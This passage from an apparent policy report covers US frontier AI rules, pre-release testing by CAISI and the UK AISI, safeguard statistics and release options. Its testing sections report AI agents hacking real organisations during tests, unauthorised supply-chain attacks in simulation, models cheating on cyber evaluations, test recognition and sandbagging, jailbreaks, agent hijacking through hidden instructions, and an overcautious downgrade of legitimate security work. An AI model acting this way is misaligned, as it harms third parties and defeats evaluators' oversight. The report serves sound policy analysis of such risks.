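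Sacks has a point that the rules could cover start-ups. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take more than 10^25 operations. According to Baker McKenzie, the vetoed SB 1047 paired a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. If 10^26 operations do cost roughly that much, 10^25 would cost about $10 million, which many start-ups can raise, and the price will probably fall. How much the rules would hurt start-ups depends on what they require. Filing a short report would be a nuisance, but a month's delay could ruin a company with three months of cash left.

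If the threshold is too high, officials may learn what a model can do only after someone has misused it, which is worse for an open-weight model than a closed one. If the threshold is too low, the companies that the law covers unnecessarily know who they are and can complain to legislators. The future victims of an attack can't do the same when it is too high. This may partly explain why California's revenue threshold rose fivefold before the bill passed.

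The best compromise is probably to set a low threshold for light duties, such as telling the government that a model exists, and to reserve release delays and outside scrutiny for models that show alarming capabilities in tests. The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on the developer's size, so a medium-sized company could build the most dangerous model of the year and avoid the bill's strictest scrutiny.

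### Keeping the line up to date

Congress can't pass a new law every time training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act would therefore let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the Act's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, with a review at least every two years. An increase could not take effect until 180 days after the final rule, and rulemaking usually takes months before that.

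Under the bill, the Under Secretary could not lower any of these thresholds, which is a serious flaw. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let smaller training runs produce dangerous models.

Other proposals give officials even less freedom. Under a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That is almost as hard as passing a law. California requires its Department of Technology to assess the state's definition by 1 January 2027, but legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust who counts as a large developer. Under the June order,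 by contrast, the NSA can change its cyber threshold quickly and without the public knowing.

The European Union's AI Act offers a useful alternative by treating compute as a first guess that evidence can correct. Its threshold is 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can add a model trained with less compute if its abilities pose systemic risks, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose them.

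Congress could give the Commerce Department a similar power to add individual models, with CAISI supplying test results and the NSA advising on classified cyber abilities. Commerce should have to publish its reasons as far as secrecy allows and hear the developer's objections, because the power could otherwise be used to punish a disfavoured company. An explicit grant from Congress would also help Commerce defend the power against a major questions challenge.

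The table lists the main American rules and bills as of December 2026, including the SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in November. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the bill will adapt as the technology changes but gives no threshold. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act groups Illinois' SB 315 with the California and New York laws.

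| Rule or bill | Status | Main test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force; review voluntary | Ability | Classified cyber score |
| California SB 53 | In force | Compute | Above 10^26; extra duties above $500 million revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Compute | Above 10^26; extra duties above $500 million revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Compute | Similar to California's |
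| Treasury investment rule | In force; covers certain deals with Chinese firms | Compute and field | Ban above 10^25, or 10^24 for mainly biological data |
| Colorado SB24-205 | Passed in 2024 | Use | "Consequential" decisions |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Compute | Above 10^26; extra duties at two levels of revenue and spending |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Senate bill | Compute | Above 10^26 |
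| Anthropic's draft | Circulated to lawmakers | Compute | Above 10^25 |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Not announced | Not announced |

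## Testing a model before release

Once a model is covered, testers need to find out what it can do, how hard its safeguards are to defeat, and how much it adds to what people can already do with existing models. The White House hasn't published its framework for this testing, but CAISI (now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI) and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), have published enough evaluations to show how a review works and where it can go wrong.

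### The steps of a review

A review starts with secure access, so that nobody can steal the model and the model can't harm outsiders. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test and found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) cites reports that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also hacked outside companies during testing.

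Cutting the model off from the internet would reduce this danger, but it could hide abilities that need internet access. AISI was still improving the security of its test systems in October, so an agency shouldn't expect to build a suitable system after a 30-day review has begun.

Testers next choose which threats to test for. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that Testing Risks of AI for National Security, a government group overseen by CAISI, concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Testers may also need to look at what a model does without permission. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target through software or suppliers that the target trusts.

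Testers should commit to a set of tests before they see any scores. CAISI (2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The third step is to measure what the model can do with its safeguards off. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes the flaw, and it earns points for each stage of an attack it completes. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, earned 21.4% of the points, against 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

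For these tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without external filters. It did not remove the refusals that developers train into the models, so the scores may understate what someone who stole a model could do after training those refusals away.

A real attack also takes many steps in a row. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

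Safeguards need their own tests, on the version that customers will use. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 cyber requests that each stated a malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose, it never refused. An official who saw only the first result would have greatly overestimated the safeguards. For GPT-5.5, AISI's experts spent six hours developing a single jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

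Testers then compare the model with those already available. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where each extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

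GLM-5.2 matched the cyber ability of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. If both models were closed, that would suggest that releasing GLM-5.2 added little marginal risk. But anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its safeguards, an important difference that comparing abilities leaves out.

The written finding should show officials how far they can rely on the results. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, for example, gives margins of error, the limits on how long each model could work, and which safeguards were on. But other officials may never see reports like it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised similar accounts with two White House officials. The restriction apparently has exceptions, since the GLM-5.2 report is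 dated July. CAISI also still publishes guidance on methods, including a November draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February.

If a developer changes the model or its safeguards in response to test results, testers have to check the new version. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

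### What fits into 30 days

A team that has its systems and tests ready could probably do most of this within the 30 days the June order allows. The main exception is laboratory trials with volunteers, since the one described earlier needed eight weeks just for its sessions.

| Step | Evidence it yields | Can it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure access | None about risk, but the other steps depend on it | Only if testers build the system beforehand |
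| Choice of threats | A fixed list of harms and likely attackers | Yes, if testers prepare the list beforehand |
| Ability with safeguards off | What a successful attacker or thief could get | Yes for cyber and computer-based biology; no for laboratory trials |
| Tests of safeguards | How much effort it takes to defeat them | Yes, though more time may reveal more faults |
| Comparison | What the model adds to existing ones | Yes, if testers have kept earlier scores |
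| Written finding | The results and their limits | Yes |
| Retesting | Whether a repair worked | Only if testers report faults early |

When the schedule is tight, retesting is the step testers are most likely to skip. If they hold their results for a final report on day 30, the developer has to repair the model after the review has ended. Testers would do better to report each serious fault as soon as they find it and keep the last ten days for checking repairs.

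### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get forbidden help from a model, and the safeguards stop every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence, testers set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

The safeguards could therefore still fail about 1% of the time. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 10,000 failures. Dividing three by the number of trials, if none failed, gives roughly the highest failure rate that is still plausible. Showing that failures are rarer than one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 trials without a failure. A perfect score on 30 requests, the number in CAISI's cyber set, would leave a failure rate of almost 10% possible.

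The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 requests aren't 300 independent trials, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the others for the same reason. In its guidance, NIST encourages evaluators to state the statistical model behind their results, which would make assumptions like this one visible.

Small samples make successes hard to interpret too. Three wins in ten attempts at The Last Ones are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* gives GPT-5.5 two wins in ten, which is no real evidence that it is weaker than Mythos. The paper also reports scores on AISI's expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos, although AISI had earlier given Mythos 73%. Mythos's two scores differ by more than the gap between the models,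 so officials shouldn't read much into either ranking.

A bigger problem is that determined users search for tricks that work, so their attempts don't behave like random trials. Drug trials can rely on similar statistics because patients' bodies don't search for ways to make a drug fail. If each new trick has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tries 300 of them has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then reuse and share the trick that worked, so the 1% figure no longer applies.

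CAISI's tests of agent hijacking show why testers should adapt their attacks to the model they are testing. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that kept adjusting its attacks to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks for fewer rounds than the American closed models did.

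Reporting how much a successful attack costs is therefore more useful than reporting what percentage of attempts fail. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat four leading models' safeguards reliably. The estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That cost would deter a casual attacker but not a criminal gang that expects to steal millions.

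### How a review can mislead officials

Testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability. On CAISI's mathematics tests, scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that GLM-5.2's developer had supplied. Results also depend on how long a model is allowed to work. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could let it continue. IFP, a think tank, points out that testers also have to experiment with the software around a model and read hundreds of pages of its output. If a team is understaffed, a low score may therefore be due more to a shortage of testers than to a weak model.

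Scores can also be too high, because a model may pass by exploiting a fault in the test instead of doing the task. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Testers need to check how the model got its answer before they count the result.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. It may also deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Recognising a test may not be difficult. In an experiment by AISI in April, an AI agent confined to a test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff, despite initial precautions. Recent models are also generally harder to monitor than earlier ones. Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work, but a test that finds no problems deserves less weight if the model may have known it was being tested.

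Old tests gradually stop showing differences between models. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, even though Mythos earned more than twice as many points on ExploitBench. AISI expects the same to happen with tests on simulated networks without defences. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in February AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold in a year, and that newer models then exceeded that pace. If a government writes its tests into a regulation, they could be useless before the regulation takes effect.

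Developers also update models after a review. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after its first results. That version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could be due to chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

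Unlike a drug, which keeps its formula after approval, an AI model can change after it is tested. A finding about a model should therefore apply only to a named version and set of safeguards, and it should list the changes that would require new tests. These should include further training in cyber or biology and any loosening of the filters, but not every small update, because retesting after each one would be impractical.

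### CAISI's staff and budget

According to IFP, CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that a basic version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything the administration has asked of it $84 million. It puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so $15 million would pay for roughly 40, with nothing left for computing. The president's request for 2027 is $27 million, but officials prepared it before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

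Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It also reports that CAISI's technical staff are widely considered among the best in Washington, but that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is only weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because CAISI may have reported faults privately. But it suggests that British testers have had more visible influence on American models than the US government's own testers.

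CAISI also lacks a permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials hired and fired one director within days in April, and that the next resigned after a few months. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House science and cyber directors, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Supporters hope this change will bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry.

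### Who should do the testing

Government staff are the natural choice for tests that use classified information about weapons or attackers. They don't depend on developers for money, but they answer to politicians. The NSA has an additional conflict of interest because it helps set the threshold for covered models and also applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, since they already have secure buildings and contracts that limit work for industry, but concedes that this would add time. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that foreign developers may be reluctant to give their models to an American intelligence agency.

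Evaluators placed inside companies could start work long before a launch and examine the model without moving its weights. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one House proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would use government employees for this. But they might come to share the views of the people they work beside. The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, is a cautionary example, because the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Government pay would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But AI evaluators would have to keep up with a model that changes from month to month, whereas an aircraft's design changes slowly after certification.

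Independent verification organizations, private bodies authorized to test or audit developers against set standards, could hire faster than the government and pay more. But a developer can choose and pay its own auditor, as the September accord allows, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay for the system with industry fees and assign an auditor to each job. Assigning auditors seems the most important part of the proposal, because industry money does less harm when developers can't use it to hire the auditor they prefer.

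An industry self-regulatory body would have the most current expertise. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let developers set one up. An insurance executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) suggests copying the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry created after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But that institute works alongside a federal regulator that can shut down a reactor, and power companies mostly didn't compete for customers. Because AI developers compete with one another, they have more reason to hide faults from each other, and the largest could write standards that burden smaller rivals.

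| Tester | Expertise | Secrets | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | High but scarce | Best for classified tests | From developers, yes; from the White House, doubtful | Slow at current staffing |
| Government evaluators inside companies | High, with close knowledge of the model | Weights stay on site | Good at first, but may weaken with familiarity | Fast, since work starts early |
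| Verification organizations | Could grow quickly | Need clearances and strict contracts | Poor if developers choose them, better if a public body does | Fast once accredited |
| Industry body | Most current | Rivals may not share | Weakest | Fast, unless members disagree |

No tester does well on every criterion, so it is probably best to divide the work. CAISI and the NSA should run the classified tests and write the finding, and accredited outside firms, assigned by a public body, should try to break the safeguards. An industry body could help by sharing new jailbreaks and testing methods among developers, but it shouldn't decide whether its own members' models have passed. CAISI would still need to grow, because someone in government has to be able to tell when an outside firm's test was too easy.

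## Choosing between general release, limited access and delay

After testers report what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up, it is formally up to the developer to decide who gets the model and when, though officials now have a good deal of influence. The developer has five main options and can use several in turn.

| Option | In cyber | In biology |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Anyone can check their own software, but attackers can search it too | Researchers everywhere get help, and so do people nobody has vetted |
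| Release with some abilities blocked | Keeps ordinary coding help but stops some honest security work | Keeps most scientific help but hinders work on pathogens and toxins |
| Access for verified users | Suits professionals who test systems for a living | Suits scientists whose institutions already supervise dangerous work |
| Access for defenders first | Strong case, because one repair can protect every user who installs it | Weaker case, because vaccines and treatments take much longer than patches |
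| Delay for everyone | Useful if the developer improves its safeguards meanwhile | Useful for the same reason |

General release makes sense when a model adds little to what people can already do, or when its safeguards have survived serious attempts to break them. It needs no list of approved users, so it doesn't exclude anyone for being small, foreign or unknown.

Blocking some abilities lets a developer offer everyone most of a model's benefits. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June 2026, sending risky cyber and biology requests to a weaker model (Expert Insights, *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, 2026). Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, said the company was being deliberately conservative and might divert some legitimate security work (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Two days after the launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported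 that Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" after a backlash over silent downgrades. Users should at least know when they are getting the weaker model. Otherwise they may trust a poor answer, or wrongly conclude that the better model can't do the job.

An ability blocked by filters remains in the model, so a good jailbreak can bring it back. If testers defeat the filters within a few hours, the model isn't ready for the public, but verified users could still have it. If the model can also find serious flaws in widely used software, defenders should get it first. Delay for everyone is harder to justify, because a developer can nearly always find some users it trusts. The main exception is a model that the developer can't yet keep secure or under control.

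### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders first access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners at the launch on 7 April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

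By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. At one partner bank, the model helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Human experts, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

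Repairs came much more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. The count is low partly because many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs that maintainers didn't announce. But several maintainers also said they were short of staff, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

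After a certain point, giving more organisations a model that finds flaws does little good unless someone also helps the people who fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund for open-source security, which the company announced in August. The fund pays in Claude credits, so it will help overworked maintainers only to the extent that AI can do their work.

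Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group given access had included too few organisations from power, water and health care. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, it announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic declined to name them, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports, so outsiders couldn't judge how well it had filled the gaps. The expansion brought the total to about 200, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

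Organisations outside the programme could still scan their own code with weaker public models. In three weeks, business customers used one of these, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws. That figure may include many minor flaws, so it isn't comparable with the 75 open-source repairs. But Anthropic reasonably attributes the faster pace to the businesses fixing their own code, without having to wait for volunteers.

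### GPT-5.6

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). OpenAI put it more mildly in public, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

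The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI argued that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after officials cleared a broad launch. The release came 13 days later than planned.

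A thirteen-day preview can't have given defenders much of a head start, because patching a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took longer than that on average. The preview's value depended mainly on what OpenAI and the government did to the model's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, which he described as a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including the Commerce and Treasury secretaries. If those changes closed serious gaps, they justified a delay of under two weeks.

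But OpenAI may have had trouble using the time well. On the day the preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation complained that even the administration didn't seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it. Officials who ask for a delay should tell the developer what they want fixed and which test result would end the delay.

### Verified access for security teams and biologists

Verification lets people with a legitimate need use abilities that the public version blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Individuals can apply only for Defense. Glasswing members receive Specialized access automatically, while Anthropic and the US government together review each new organisation in depth. Officials therefore already help decide who gets the strongest cyber tools, separately from any review under the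 June executive order.

Anthropic aims to reply to applicants within seven business days. It may reject organisations whose identity it can't confirm, that could be forced to hand over access, or that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Approved users must let Anthropic keep records of their requests, with some exceptions, so that it can look for misuse. By 15 December, Defense users must also adopt phishing-resistant logins, which is sensible because a thief who took over a verified account would get the same access as its owner.

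Biologists have separate programmes. Life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's biology programme allows work ranging from vaccine development to supervised teaching, provided an institution has authorised it. This condition relies on existing supervision, since universities and companies already have staff who review dangerous experiments.

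Filters get in the way of legitimate biologists. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. It offers relief to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, so a scientist at a small college may face the friction without a way around it.

Anthropic's test results suggest that the average loss from safeguards is small. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. But an average can hide a much larger loss in one field, such as virology, where questions may set off the filter more often. Developers could settle much of this argument by publishing how often their filters block verified scientists in each field.

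### Anthropic's pause on general releases

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that try to recognise harmful requests and answers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

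The pause ends when the filters are good enough, not on a fixed date. This is sensible because waiting doesn't improve a filter by itself. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, which should help. The weakness is that Anthropic both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. The company could fix this by agreeing in advance with outside evaluators on a test, such as a minimum cost for an attack that reliably defeats the filters.

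Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also announced a different delay, of at least six weeks, in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a critique from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both views could be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead and still do little to reduce the risk.

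### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help officials decide whether to hold a model back. Suppose a developer limits a model to selected partners for *d* months before general release. The cost is the benefit that everyone else loses:

cost = d × B × (1 − s)

Here *B* is the monthly benefit of general release, and *s* is the share of that benefit that limited access preserves. The gain has two parts:

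gain = d × H + r × H × (T − d)

*H* is the expected harm per month of general release. The first part of the gain is the harm avoided during the hold. The second is the harm avoided afterwards because defenders have repaired flaws or the developer has improved its filters. *r* is the share of later harm that this preparation removes, and *T* is the number of months until a similar model is freely available, which depends largely on how fast open-weight models catch up.

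The following figures are illustrative. Suppose general release is worth $1 billion a month, limited access preserves 40% of that, expected harm is $300 million a month and a similar model will be freely available in six months. If a one-month hold removes 30% of later harm:

cost = 1 × $1 billion × 0.6 = $600 million

gain = $300 million + 0.3 × $300 million × 5 = $750 million

The hold is worthwhile by $150 million. The table shows what happens if the preparation achieves less or the hold lasts longer.

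| Length of hold | Later harm removed | Cost | Gain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30% | $600 million | $750 million | Hold |
| 1 month | 10% | $600 million | $450 million | Release |
| 2 months | 35% | $1,200 million | $1,020 million | Release after 1 month |

The second month of delay costs another $600 million but adds only $270 million to the gain, because most of the useful preparation happened in the first. The second month would be justified only if the preparation removed about 63% of later harm instead of 35%.

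The value of a hold therefore depends on what people do during it. With these figures, a one-month hold breaks even if the preparation removes 20% of later harm. Delaying the model for everyone would be worse than limited access, because the cost would rise to $1 billion and defenders would have no model to prepare with. A hold is also worth less when a rival is close behind. If a similar model would be freely available in three months instead of six, the gain in the first example would fall to $480 million, and general release would be the better choice.

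The calculation gives a different result for the riskiest biology abilities. A month isn't long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine, so *r* may be close to zero unless the developer improves its filters. But if verified scientists do most of the valuable work, *s* may be high. If verified access preserved 90% of the benefit and the other figures stayed the same, each month of restriction would cost $100 million in lost benefits and prevent $300 million of harm, even with no preparation. This is a reason to limit some biology abilities to verified users until similar abilities are freely available elsewhere, while releasing the rest of the model to everyone.

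These sums leave out a lot, most importantly, perhaps, rare catastrophes. If general release added a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of a disaster costing $10 trillion, expected harm would rise by $1 billion a month, and a one-month hold would be worthwhile even if nobody used the time to prepare. Officials shouldn't ignore such a chance just because nobody can estimate it precisely. But they also shouldn't justify every delay by imagining a large enough disaster, so they should have to point to test results that make the disaster plausible.

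An estimate of costs and benefits in dollars leaves out deaths unless someone assigns them a monetary value. Patients could die if someone used a released model to attack a hospital, but they could also die if the government withheld a model that would have helped a doctor notice a dangerous illness.

The inputs are uncertain too, and the people who supply them have a stake in the decision. A developer knows the most about the benefits of its model, but it also earns money by releasing it. Officials are likely to be blamed for an attack but not for a discovery that came a month late, so they may overestimate the harm. Officials should try the calculation with a range of figures. If small changes in the figures change the answer, a short hold with specific tasks and a fixed end date is safer than an open-ended one.

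### Choosing trusted partners

The choice of partners affects how much benefit a hold preserves and how much preparation gets done. In the June expansion of Glasswing, Anthropic looked for organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good way to choose the first partners, because those organisations' repairs protect the most people.

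A rural hospital or small water utility would fail that test. Many such organisations couldn't do much with direct access anyway, because they have nobody to sort through hundreds of reported flaws. The developer should give early access to the companies that make their medical-record software and control systems. Small organisations also need someone to check how their own networks are set up, because a software maker can't fix setup problems remotely.

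Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, staff at an approved security firm can run the model on a customer's systems and give the customer a report or repaired code, but the customer can't use the model directly. Anthropic says this carries less risk because someone who receives only a patch can't ask the model for an attack. CISA could pay for such services as part of its work under the June order. The models are also getting cheaper. Mythos Preview cost Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens once their credits ran out, and Mythos 5.2 starts at $8.

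Universities need a different approach because their value lies in research and training people. A developer can check how a university supervises dangerous work, approve the whole institution, and let it assign access to named staff and students. Larger universities or national laboratories could sponsor researchers from small colleges, which would widen access without requiring the developer to investigate every laboratory. Independent security researchers should also have access, because they find many flaws that companies miss. Anthropic gives them access at its Defense level, but not at the more advanced levels.

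Limited access shouldn't depend on personal connections. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, a process that probably favoured those that already had connections. The Center for American Progress raises the worse possibility that an administration could secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. Published criteria, an open application and a deadline for replies would make both problems less likely. Reserving some places for hospitals, utilities and universities would also keep large technology companies from taking them all.

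Limited access should include allies as well. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access to Mythos Preview (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Sharing a model abroad is risky because a foreign government could force a company to hand over its access or pass what it learns to someone else. The developer can reduce these risks by keeping the model on its own servers and giving some partners only the finished software fixes. Leaving allies out could also harm Americans, because a hospital in Ohio may depend on software that a company in Germany maintains.

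## Models whose weights can be downloaded

A developer can vet users, monitor for misuse and withdraw a model only while it keeps the weights private. Officials can assess a closed model with its safeguards in place, but for an open-weight model they have to consider what people could do with it over several years, without safeguards and with any extra training.

Attackers may not have to train away a model's refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but that testers got past these refusals by trying again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it.

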